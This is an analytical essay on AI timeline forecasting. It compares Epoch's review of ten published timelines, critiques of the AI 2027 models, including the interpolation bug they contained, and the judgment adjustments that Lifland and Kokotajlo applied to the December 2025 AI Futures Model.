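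Their spending forecast was also too low. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had spent about $50 million training GPT-4 by August 2022, so spending had already passed the $35 million forecast for 2024 before it was submitted. The forecasters couldn't have known this, since OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-4 yet. But they had also expected spending to grow much more slowly than it had in the past.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extrapolates the current trend. That is some evidence against departing from a trend by judgment, at least over two or three years, but it is much weaker evidence about forecasts for 2070. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between short-run accuracy and people's views on long-run risks, so we can't use the early misses to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. By 2026 the median expert on the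 institute's standing panel put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

### Epoch's review of ten timelines

In 2023 Epoch AI reviewed ten published timelines and divided them into two groups. Model-based timelines are the outputs of explicit models. Judgment-based timelines are forecasts from individuals or groups, who may have used models but didn't have to follow them.

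The model-based group includes biological anchors and the semi-informative priors that Karnofsky used. Of the other three, one extrapolates the rate of major AI discoveries, one forecasts when someone could scan and simulate a whole human brain, and one extrapolates from past economic transformations. The judgment-based group has Cotra's 2022 forecast, Karnofsky's forecast, a survey of 738 machine-learning researchers by the organisation AI Impacts, the combined forecast of 314 users of the prediction site Metaculus, and a forecast by eight members of Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting contests.

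Eight members of Epoch's staff weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and each judgment-based forecast by how likely they thought the forecasters were to be well calibrated. Epoch scaled the weights to add up to one within each group and averaged them.

| Source | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
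| **Model-based** | | | | | |
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Past economic transformations | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Rate of discoveries | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| *Weighted aggregate* | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |
| **Judgment-based** | | | | | |
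| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| *Weighted aggregate* | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 | |

Epoch interpolated several of these figures by fitting a smooth curve to the points each source had published, and it warned that the curves would miss some of what people believed. Karnofsky, for example, gave "more than a 10% chance" by 2036, but Epoch's curve leaves out that figure and puts him at 10% by 2024 and 24% by 2030.

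The judgment-based aggregate is 44 years earlier than the model-based one. Epoch averaged probabilities for the models and odds for the judgments, but this explains little of the difference, since a plain average of the judgment-based probabilities also gives about 57% by 2050. Epoch suggests that most of the forecasters looked at recent progress in machine learning and trends in its inputs. Three of the five models instead rely on broad historical rates, which Epoch calls an outside view, and all three have medians after 2100.

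Epoch also warned that the weights don't necessarily reflect anyone's all-things-considered view. They must add up to one, so someone who thought all five models were poor would still have to divide the full weight among them. Unlike the shrinking formula, which allows for the model being wrong, Epoch's weights don't allow for all five being wrong. A staff member could therefore help produce a median of 2089 while personally expecting TAI in 2045.

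The staff disagreed far more about the models than about the judgment-based forecasts. Their weights on biological anchors ranged from 0.14 to 0.83. Applying the eight sets of weights to the models' published probabilities gives a 16% to 41% chance of TAI by 2050, depending on the set. The same calculation for the judgment-based forecasts gives 54% to 59%, because those forecasts were close to each other and the choice of weights hardly mattered.

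### Does judgment narrow the spread?

On most measures, the judgment-based forecasts are closer together.

| | Model-based range | Judgment-based range |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 1% to 8% | 12% to 29% |
| By 2050 | 8% to 47% | 40% to 63% |
| By 2100 | 15% to 88% | 67% to 97% |
| Median | 2052 to after 3000 | 2039 to 2060 |

The exception is 2030, where the judgments span 17 percentage points and the models span only 7, because all the models give low probabilities for a date that early.

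Cotra is the only person whose model and own forecast both appear in the table, so the table as a whole is not a before-and-after comparison. Her forecast was 12 years earlier than her model's median, which put it closer to the Samotsvety and Metaculus forecasts but further from Karnofsky's forecast, the AI Impacts survey and the other four models.

The width of the model-based range also depends on which models Epoch included. The semi-informative priors leave out most of what is known about AI by design, and nobody offered them as a complete forecast. Without the three outside-view models, only biological anchors and whole brain emulation remain. Their medians are 12 years apart, compared with 21 years between the earliest and latest judgments, and their probabilities for 2050 differ by 22 percentage points, compared with 23 for the judgments. The judgments then no longer span a narrower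 range than the models, though two models are a tiny sample.

Three of the five judgment-based sources are themselves combined forecasts. An average over 738 researchers doesn't show how much they disagreed, so a set of such averages will look more uniform than a set of individual forecasts. The sources also share information. Karnofsky drew on Cotra's report, and Samotsvety's members earned their places on the team partly through strong results on Metaculus, another of the five sources.

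If the tournament's superforecasters are added to the judgment-based group, the result depends on which milestone is treated as the same question. Their median of 2060 for advanced AI would leave the range of medians unchanged. Their 3% probability of explosive growth by 2100 would widen the range of probabilities for 2100 to 3% to 97%, which is wider than the models' range. Epoch's ten sources already mix several milestones.

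The tournament allows a more direct comparison between two parties who used the same model. For 2050, Cotra's inputs give 46% and the superforecasters' give 20%, a difference of 26 points. Their stated forecasts differ more. Cotra's own forecast in 2022 was 60% by 2050. The superforecasters gave TAI 3.75% by 2070, so their figure for 2050 should be no higher, which makes the difference at least 56 points. It is still about 47 points with their answer for AGI and about 39 with their answer for Bostrom. Only their answer for advanced AI, a much lower bar, might bring the two sides closer. The superforecasters' answer for TAI was lower than their inputs implied, whatever the reason, and Cotra's revisions raised her forecast, so both changes widened the difference.

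*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of argument, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views on existential risk. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI fell by 38% during the tournament, while the AI specialists' rose by 35%. On the Bostrom question, the superforecasters' standard deviation fell by 42% and the specialists' tripled. There were only five to nine specialists, so one or two people changing their minds could have caused the increase.

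## The AI 2027 timelines forecast: a discount for unknown errors, and the errors later found

In April 2025 Eli Lifland published two timeline models and a forecast that was later than either model's. He suspected that the models contained mistakes he hadn't found. Over the next eight months he and his critics found several and estimated how many months each shifted the models' forecasts, so his discount for unknown errors can be compared with the estimated effects of the errors they found.

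*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over coding in early 2027 and become superintelligent within about a year. It uses models to predict when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder (SC). An SC is a system that the company could run, using 5% of its compute, in thirty times as many copies as it has research engineers, with each copy doing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the best engineer. The forecast assumes no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply chain disruption.

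### The two models

The time-horizon-extension model projects METR's trend in time horizons, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, forward to the length a superhuman coder (SC) would need. In March 2025, the best public system could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take people 15 minutes.

Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to handle real coding projects that take about six months. METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and the people METR timed were neither the best programmers nor familiar with the code, so he raised the requirement on METR's scale twentyfold, to ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. He adjusted this input before the model produced any date. His co-author, Nikola Jurkovic, set the requirement at only a month and a half.

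Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years of 2,000 hours each takes about 16 doublings. Both modelers put the current doubling time at four and a half months, and at that pace the doublings take six years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take about three years. Lifland gave each of these two scenarios a 45% chance and left 10% for a trend that slows down. He also added about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better systems than they have released.

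The model then shortens the estimated time to an SC, because less capable AI systems would already speed up research. With every input at its median and a steady doubling time, it gives September 2028, according to AI Futures Project. Without the research speed-up, the figures above would give mid-2031, almost three years later. The speed-up calculation later turned out to contain the most serious mistakes.

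The benchmarks-and-gaps model starts from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. The modelers forecast when AI will score about as well as the best person could in eight hours, then add the time needed to close the remaining gaps between RE-Bench and the real job. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also took part. The table gives median estimates in months, at the pace of AI progress in 2024.

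| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

These medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The modelers had some data for longer tasks and for cost and speed, and much less for the rest. "Anything else" allows for abilities that an SC needs and nobody listed, so the output already includes a small discount for unknown unknowns. That discount doesn't cover mistakes in the equations or the code.

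The first model combines every difference between METR's tests and real work into one number, the required time horizon. The second estimates the differences separately, but most of those estimates are guesses. Neither accounts for the chips researchers need to run experiments, a possible shortage of training data, or research getting harder as the easy ideas run out.

### What the forecasters stated

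The table gives median years for an SC, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Forecaster | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps | Stated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch | none | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

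All three moved their medians later. Lifland's models gave August 2027 and December 2028, so a median in 2030 is two and a half to three and a half years later than the first and one to two years later than the second. The second is the fairer baseline because it came from the benchmarks-and-gaps model, which he gave significantly more weight.

The earliest and latest medians were five years apart on the benchmarks-and-gaps model and remained five years apart after the adjustments. But the difference between Lifland's median and Jurkovic's grew from one year to two, while the difference between Lifland's and FutureSearch's shrank from four years to three.

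Jurkovic's late tail fell between those of his two models, as a rough average of them would. Lifland first gave 2050 as his 90th percentile, then changed it to "after 2050" four days after publication. Without that change, his stated forecast would have had a shorter late tail than that of the model he trusted more.

Lifland and Jurkovic call the last column "all-things-considered". They say it accounts for both models and other influences "such as geopolitics and macroeconomics", but give no breakdown. This description fits badly with the forecast's conditions. If the forecast assumes no war, government slowdown or supply-chain disruption, it already excludes most of the ways geopolitics could delay an SC. A recession that reduced investment in AI would still count, but it seems a weak reason to move a median by one to three years.

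Lifland later gave different reasons. He thought the model might rest on confused reasoning or a poor framework, and might leave out important factors. He also gave some weight to other heuristics and alternative models, which on the whole pointed to later dates.

The last reason matters because suspected errors alone justify a wider distribution but not a later median, unless they are more likely to make the date too early than too late. Lifland had other grounds for a later median. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he recalls that a year before publication his median for AGI was in the mid-2030s. After the modeling work and METR's new data, it was about 2031, a year after his median for an SC. His adjustment was a discount relative to the model, but it was also a partial update from his earlier view, much as in the formula for shrinking toward a prior.

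### Judgment inside the model: titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of both models. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, which predicted that AI would reach the target score in 2026, but titotal found that the simulation never used it. Instead, each forecaster had set a range of dates by hand, from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. titotal thought the write-up gave the impression that the dates came from data.

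Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo replied that they strongly favoured intuitive adjustments on top of quantitative modeling when estimating parameters, but agreed that they should have made this adjustment clearer. They have a good case for using judgment, because the fitted curve depends on an assumed maximum score. When titotal estimated the maximum from the data instead, the curve levelled off near AI's existing scores, well below those of solutions people had already written. No purely mechanical fit would have given a sensible date. But the only reason they published for departing from the curve was that three months had passed without a new record, which hardly explains a range that extends to 2031.

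A second complaint was about the curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the time horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2028 whatever its starting value. When someone replaced the initial 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026. So in the runs that used this curve, the evidence about what AI could already do had little influence on the date. Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but they still thought some acceleration was likely, because someone who can complete a hundred-year project needs few new skills for a five-hundred-year one.

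titotal also tested the research speed-up by running it backward. The multiplier for how much AI speeds up research was about 1.1 at the start of the simulation, but by 2022 it had fallen to about 0.6, as if AI had been slowing researchers down. Lifland and Kokotajlo said they hadn't had a chance to look into this part of the critique in depth, and that the speed-up seemed reasonable to them intuitively.

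In December 2025 the team disclosed a bug in exactly this calculation. With Lifland's median inputs, the multiplier should rise from 1.1 today to 8.5 when an SC arrives. Write x for the share of the distance covered. The intended and actual formulas were:

intended: 1 + 0.1 · (7.5 / 0.1)^x

in the code: 1.1 · (8.5 / 1.1)^x

The two formulas agree at the start and at the end. Halfway, the intended formula gives 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Since the model treats algorithms as half of AI progress and compute as the other half, overall progress at that point ran at about twice its 2024 pace instead of 1.4 times. For dates before the start, x is negative. The intended formula then approaches 1, while the one in the code falls toward zero, so the bug caused titotal's strange result for 2022. Lifland was right to suspect in general that the model contained errors, but his intuition did not lead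 him to recognise this one when a critic pointed to its effects.

### Does a discount excuse a weak model?

titotal wanted models to have strong conceptual justification or validation against existing data before anyone bases decisions on them, and thought these had neither. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from December 2025, accepts that the original had important limitations and a few outright errors, but argues that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". On the whole, the team disagreed with most of the criticisms and did not think the problems made the model bad.

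The discount is a reasonable defence for Lifland's own forecast, because someone who has to name a date can learn from a flawed model if they don't trust it too far. One reader suspected that the modelers had tuned the inputs until the output matched what they already believed. Lifland said he had tried not to do this but had probably done it implicitly to some extent. Still, the modeling work changed people's minds, which would have been unlikely if it had only repeated their intuitions. Lifland's AGI median moved several years earlier, while Kokotajlo's moved from 2027 to 2028, in significant part because of the same models. The gap between their medians shrank from roughly eight years to about three. They were also working together on the scenario at the time, so some of the convergence may have come from talking to each other.

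The discount is much less useful when the model serves as public evidence, because people who used the code, or cited its output in support of an SC in 2027, got the errors without the discount. titotal set the all-things-considered forecast aside because the forecasters had published nothing about how they reached it. A critic can run an equation backward and find that it gives implausible results, but can't test a bare forecast of 2030 that way.

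The year in the scenario's title came from Kokotajlo, not from the models. Lifland says that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, and that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 later would have taken a lot of work. The team wrote the timelines forecast late in the project, mainly to explain its reasoning. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Lifland had hesitated to include one earlier, partly because he feared some readers would dismiss the forecast as useless.

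There is no sign that the discount for unknown errors made the team slower to look for errors, though allowing for errors in advance could also have that effect. The team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes in the model and corrected it several times. But even with the discount, Lifland and Kokotajlo at first underestimated how much the corrections would matter. They wrote that titotal's critique would not significantly move their overall median, then edited the reply to say that it plausibly would.

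### How much the errors were worth

Lifland had already revised both models in May 2025, after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. He ran 5,000 simulations to measure the effect of each change on the median.

| Change in May 2025 | Time-horizon extension (months) | Benchmarks and gaps (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Research gets harder as it advances | +13 | +8 |
| Acceleration becomes more likely at longer time horizons | +5 | −1 |
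| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | +3 | +2 |
| Software's share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New projection for growth in research staff | 0 | +4 |
| New projection for growth in compute | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shorten | +1 | +1 |
| **All changes together** | **+18** | **+15** |

The individual effects don't add up exactly, because each comes from a separate set of simulations. The new medians were February 2029 and March 2030.

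The first row corrects an assumption the modelers hadn't realised they were making. Suppose the total amount of research ever done on algorithms doubles every year, each doubling brings the same improvement, and AI then permanently doubles every researcher's productivity. In the April models, algorithms would improve twice as fast from then on. In the corrected version, total research eventually reaches twice what it would otherwise have been. That is one extra doubling, so algorithms end up a year ahead but improve no faster than they would have without the boost.

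Fixing the interpolation bug moved the time-horizon model's median later by about another nine months. AI Futures Project reports that correcting every fault titotal and Johnson had raised moved that median from August 2027 to November 2029, or 27 months in all. The team gives no equivalent figure for the other model. If fixing the bug moved that model's median by the same nine months, its corrected median would be around the end of 2030, 24 months later than it was in April.

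Lifland's discount was about as large as these corrections. His discount from the time-horizon model was 29 to 40 months, and the corrections to that model came to 27 months. His discount from the benchmarks-and-gaps model was 13 to 24 months, and the corrections came to 15 months, or about 24 with the bug included. Jurkovic had moved only about a year from models that shared the same code. If the corrections had a similar effect with his inputs, his discount was probably too small.

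The successor, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, suggests a larger error. With every input at its median, the old time-horizon model gives January 2027 for an SC and the new one gives December 2031. AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Difference from the April 2025 model | Years later |
|---|---|
| Research gets harder, and early AI systems speed it up less | 2 |
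| Experiments need compute as well as researchers | 1 |
| Slower growth in compute and research staff | 1 |
| Revised parameters, mainly for the time-horizon trend | 1 |

The interpolation bug, included in the first row, accounts for half of the reduced speed-up from early AI systems. The other half comes from a choice of curve that the team now considers too optimistic. The second row matters because faster coding doesn't create more chips. If AI writes an experiment's code in an hour instead of a week, the experiment may still have to wait for a free computer.

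The first two rows are the clearest errors and total about three years. The other two are mostly changes of mind about inputs. Lifland's discount of two and a half to three and a half years from the time-horizon model was therefore about as large as the errors, but only half to two thirds of the whole five-year revision. He discounted his preferred model by only one to two years. That model already included explicit gaps that the time-horizon model lacked, and the team published no breakdown for it, so it is unknown how much of the five years applies to it.

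Nearly all the corrections moved the date later, which supports Lifland's decision to shift the median instead of only widening the distribution. He also found a mistake in his reasoning about how quickly an SC would become cheap and fast, and correcting it would have lengthened that step too. But the errors people found may not be representative, because critics who thought the dates were too early had more reason to look for mistakes in that direction.

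If a forecaster has correctly allowed for unknown errors, finding errors of about the expected size should not change the stated forecast. The May corrections moved the benchmarks-and-gaps median to March 2030, almost exactly the date Lifland had already stated. But by July he had moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, citing the corrections and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. He seems to have applied a new discount to the corrected model. That can be reasonable, since a model in which people keep finding mistakes probably contains more. It also means that his original 2030 forecast had not fully allowed for the problems found later.

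### Lifland's verdict

In December 2025 Lifland compared his stated median of 2030 with the model's December 2028 and wrote that 2030 "looks more right". He took this as a reason to push the new model's dates later too, but by less, because the team had tested that model more thoroughly.

He is right that the code did not calculate what it was meant to, and the date an SC arrives won't change that. But he considers 2030 the better date because a later model, along with his other views at the time, pointed to later dates. By that standard, he should have discounted more. The later model's SC median was about five years after August 2027, which puts it in 2032, the same year FutureSearch's forecasters had got from the old benchmarks-and-gaps model before any adjustment.

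The new model is not an independent check either. Lifland helped build it and chose the inputs behind this comparison, after months in which critics persuaded him the old dates were too early. If he had become too pessimistic about AI's effect on research, the mistake would have influenced both the new model and his opinion of the old discount.

The successor's forecasts soon changed too. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder, a somewhat easier milestone than an SC, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount. Scoring the 2025 discount against the new forecasts would therefore have given different results in December and April.

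Very little of the five-year revision came from AI progress observed after April 2025. AI Futures Project attributes about 0.6 years of it to 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland's median inputs predicted, though it notes that a recent system did well at the 50% level. The team says that improving the model changed its views more than the new evidence did.

Events so far have only weakly tested the dates. Lifland's April models gave about a 10% chance of an SC by late 2025, and his stated forecast gave about 10% by some point in 2026. No SC had arrived by the end of 2025, but this barely favours his forecast over the models, because they had also given that result a chance of about 90%. If an SC arrives in 2027, the uncorrected time-horizon model, despite its bug, will have come closer than his discounted forecast.

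## The AI Futures Model of December 2025: one author shifts, the other widens

The AI Futures Project published its AI Futures Model at the end of December 2025, with separate results for Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who each chose their own parameters and then adjusted the output. Lifland had discounted his April 2025 models for unknown errors, and he discounted this one too, setting his median date for an Automated Coder (AC) about a year and a half later than the model's. Kokotajlo kept the model's median and added probability to both the early and the late tail.

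### From automated coding to superintelligence

In the model's first stage, AI takes over coding. The model extrapolates METR's time horizons to the length at which an AI company would no longer need human coders. Progress slows as growth in compute and staff slows, and speeds up as AI helps with research. Lifland's median guess for that length was 125 years of human working time, and Kokotajlo's was three years. Both then assumed a doubling time of five and a half months. If that stayed constant, the difference between their guesses would alone put their dates two and a half years apart. The difference matters less in their forecasts because both expected each doubling to take less time than the one before.

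In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the modelers' term for skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. Chips still limit how many experiments a company can run, so running better ones becomes the main way to speed up. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches the best human researcher's.

The third stage is takeoff to superintelligence, meaning AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. An earlier milestone in this stage is TED-AI (Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model mainly tracks skill at AI research, and its authors call the conversion from that skill to general ability very rough.

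Whether takeoff feeds on itself depends on two quantities. Each doubling of software efficiency makes further gains harder, and multiplies the research effort needed to keep up the pace by 2^β. But each doubling of effective compute also improves AI's research taste, by a factor of 2^m. If taste is the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed takes b times as long as the one before, where

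b = 2^(β/m − 1)

The median parameters, β = 0.315 and m = 0.248, give b = 1.2. Each doubling then takes 20% longer than the last, so better taste alone does not produce runaway progress. In 38% of simulations, b is below 1 and the doublings get faster. Growth in compute shortens takeoff in either case.

### Lifland: later coding, faster takeoff

| | Model output | Lifland's stated forecast |
|---|---|---|
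| AC, median | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| AC, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| AC to superintelligence in under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| AC to superintelligence in under 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| TED-AI, median | about mid-2036 | January 2035 |

Lifland moved AC later mainly because he expected the model to have limitations and mistakes that nobody had found. He meant this adjustment to be smaller than his April one, but measured in months it was hardly smaller. His April forecast was 13 to 24 months later than his preferred model's output, and in December he moved AC about 18 months later. As a share of the time left until the model's median, the April adjustment was somewhere between 30% and 55%, and the December one was about a third.

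Lifland's December shift also accounts for data. He explains in AI Futures Project's announcement that the model implicitly assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. He noted that data could be more or less of a bottleneck than that, but guessed that modeling it would lengthen timelines a bit, at least if companies can't fully rely on AI-generated training data. He didn't say how much of the shift was for data and how much was for mistakes, so the part for mistakes may have been well under 18 months.

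Lifland also changed the shape of the distribution, moving the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Adding a year and a half to every date would have moved it to about 2063 or 2064, and stretching all the waiting times by the same proportion as the median would have moved it to about 2074. He went further than both, so he trusted the model less for later dates. The team's rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has lasted supports this. METR's trend covers roughly six years, and the simulations that reach AC in the 2050s or later extend it for much longer than that.

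Lifland adjusted the takeoff results in the opposite direction, toward faster takeoffs. The model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These take longer to have an effect than better software, but he thought they might make a substantial difference within as little as a year. He also expected companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move toward research that needs less compute. He added 17 percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than three years, 13 of them for takeoffs lasting between one and three years. That fits his first reason, because chip factories can contribute little to a takeoff that lasts only months.

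Lifland believed that unknown mistakes point toward both a later AC and a slower takeoff, but for takeoff he thought the omitted accelerators outweighed them. Davidson's model had already included automated hardware research, so its omission here was a known gap, and the direction of its effect was also known. The authors say their model gives too little probability to takeoffs shorter than ten years.

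For TED-AI, the faster takeoff outweighs the later AC. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) puts Lifland's median for TED-AI a year and a half earlier than the model's, and his median for AC a year and a half later. His adjustments cut the gap between the two medians from about five and a half years to about two and a half. Adding time to all of the model's dates out of caution, as his AC forecast alone might suggest, would have moved TED-AI later instead.

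### Kokotajlo: the same median and fatter tails

Kokotajlo first said that he didn't immediately know whether his own view should be earlier or later than the model's. He called it the best existing model of how AI might automate AI research, but said he didn't trust it that much for timelines and trusted it even less for takeoff, though no other single method seemed better to him. He then listed reasons to adjust in each direction.

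| Consideration | Effect on his timeline |
|---|---|
| Intuition that AC is no more than five years away | Earlier |
| Private information | Earlier |
| General caution | Later |
| A plain exponential trend in time horizons | Later |
| Possible need for continual learning and better data efficiency | Later, if AC requires them |
| Faster progress since 2024 | Earlier if it lasts |
| Flaws in the time-horizon data | Unclear |
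| Extrapolated AI revenue | Little change |

Kokotajlo thought his intuitions were probably wrong where they clashed with the model, and he mostly went with the model. He still gave them some weight because they had served him well before, as in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 scenario he called "basically entirely intuition-based". The model's median was already within five years, so his intuition that AC must arrive by 2030 conflicted with only the later half of the distribution. On its own, that intuition would have led him to trim the late tail. He made the tail fatter, so his other doubts must have outweighed it there.

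Many of those doubts concern METR's trend. He didn't know whether it would stay exponential, what its current slope was, or whether AC requires a time horizon of a month or a century. The people METR timed on longer tasks also seemed more skilled than those it timed on shorter ones. METR's curve-fitting method can also lower a system's measured time horizon when the system improves at some tasks. He guessed that these last two flaws made little difference in practice.

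Kokotajlo's date for AC depends heavily on the choice of curve. A plain exponential puts it in 2034, or in 2030 if the time horizon were to keep doubling every four months, as it had recently. He was inclined to think that this pace came from companies scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which they had begun in 2024, and that it would not last. Companies can't keep increasing reinforcement learning so fast once it takes up most of their training compute. He considered it plausible but unlikely that time horizons had instead started the steep climb that his preferred curve predicts shortly before AC.

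Kokotajlo would have preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, as the 2026 version of the model described by Lifland and colleagues does, but in December he lacked the data, so he used revenue instead. The leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of world GDP, around the end of 2031. That date is for AGI rather than AC, and it is only a year later than his own median for TED-AI, so it gave him little reason to change his forecast.

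Kokotajlo's private information is the hardest part to assess. He wrote that it pushed him toward somewhat shorter timelines, and that he expected to move earlier again as he got more of it over the next few months. A forecaster who expects new evidence to raise the probability of AC by some date should already have raised it by the expected amount. Kokotajlo's remark suggests that he had not fully done so. However, this rule applies to probabilities, and a median can shift predictably even when every probability is right. His median moved more than a year earlier by April, but the reasons the team published were mostly new public data.

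Kokotajlo also agreed with Lifland that he should err on the side of caution, which for him meant somewhat longer timelines. But he had reasons for a shorter median that Lifland didn't cite, and he judged that the reasons on each side roughly balanced. Cotra had reached a similar balance in 2020 but left her model's tails unchanged, which is harder to defend than Kokotajlo's decision to widen his.

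He gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would not exist even in 2050, and described both as somewhat higher than in the model. Like Lifland, he moved probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. He also questioned the model's link between early arrival of AC and fast takeoff, because if AC arrives late, companies will have accumulated far more chips by then and takeoff might be extremely fast.

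### How far apart they ended up

The adjustments widened the spread between the two for AC and probably narrowed it for what follows.

| | Lifland, output to stated | Kokotajlo, output to stated | Spread after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC, median | late 2030 to mid-2032 | late 2029, unchanged | about 2.5 years, up from 1 |
| TED-AI, median | mid-2036 to January 2035 | to December 2030 | about 4 years |
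| AC to superintelligence, median | 5 years to 2 years | to 1.5 years | about half a year |

For AC, Lifland's shift accounts for all of the increase. Kokotajlo's median of late 2029 comes from the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, which lists it as his earlier figure. The same update puts Lifland's earlier figure at early 2032 instead of mid-2032, which would make the final spread a little over two years but wouldn't change the direction.

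For TED-AI, the change in the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians depends on how much Kokotajlo's faster takeoff moved his own date. If it didn't move his median, the gap fell from about five and a half years to four. Lifland moved his date a year and a half earlier, so the gap would have grown only if Kokotajlo had moved his earlier by more than that. Kokotajlo's stated median for TED-AI is only about a year after his median for AC, so a shift that large would mean his adjustments cut the time between the two milestones by more than half.

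Kokotajlo and Lifland very likely converged on takeoff. Their model outputs would have differed by less than half a year only if Kokotajlo's median was at least four and a half years, close to Lifland's five. That is unlikely, because Kokotajlo's parameters generally made things happen faster. Both thought the model omitted the same accelerators and corrected for them in the same direction, so the author with the slower output had a larger correction to make.

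In January 2026 the team corrected its comparison between the new model and the April ones. The correction moved the new model's date for a superhuman coder slightly later and made the takeoff after it a bit slower. The team did not mention AC or the adjustments in its correction notes, so the table above doesn't change. The error is a small example of the unknown mistakes Lifland was allowing for. The team found it within ten days, and correcting it moved both results in the direction he expected.

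Lifland and Kokotajlo also disagreed less about the near future than their medians suggest. Lifland gave a 10% chance of AC by the middle of 2027, and Kokotajlo gave a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026. These events are not quite the same, but anyone planning for the next year would have gotten much the same warning from both.

The project's website displayed dates from a single run with Lifland's median parameters. According to AI Futures Project, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others reported these dates as Kokotajlo's view. They were not necessarily Lifland's median forecast either, because a single run with median parameters can differ from the median of many simulations. The team later changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's parameters.

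### Should unknown errors move the median?

If a model puts AC five years away and an unknown error is equally likely to double or halve the wait, AC arrives in either ten years or two and a half. The average wait rises to six and a quarter years, but AC still has an even chance of arriving within five. Since AC can't arrive in the past, errors can subtract only a few years but can add decades, which is a reason for a longer late tail. As with the April discount, the median should move only if errors are more likely to make the date too early than too late.

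Lifland's shift implies a fairly strong view that the model's date is more likely to be too early than too late. He lengthened the median wait by about a third, from a little under five years to six and a half. If errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, a shift of that size implies about a 66% chance that the model's date is too early when a typical error changes the wait by a factor of two, and about 76% when the factor is only 1.5. The possible data shortage could partly justify this view.

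The formula for shrinking toward a prior makes the same shift look more modest. A smooth curve through Lifland's two output figures gives about a 57% chance of AC by mid-2032. To lower that to 50%, he would need to put a weight of 0.87 on the model and only the remaining eighth or so on a prior in which AC almost never arrives by then. Such a small weight is enough only because the prior is so late. If AC were as likely to come early as late when the model is wrong, the same weight would not move the median.

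There are good reasons to expect the forecasts to be too early. Large projects tend to run late because planners leave out necessary steps, which can only add time. A single missing skill could delay AC, since a company must be willing to give up all its human engineers. Kokotajlo named two possible missing skills, learning continually on the job and learning from less data. He wouldn't have been very surprised if AI had come only a small fraction of the way to human level in either. The corrections to the April models also moved nearly every date later.

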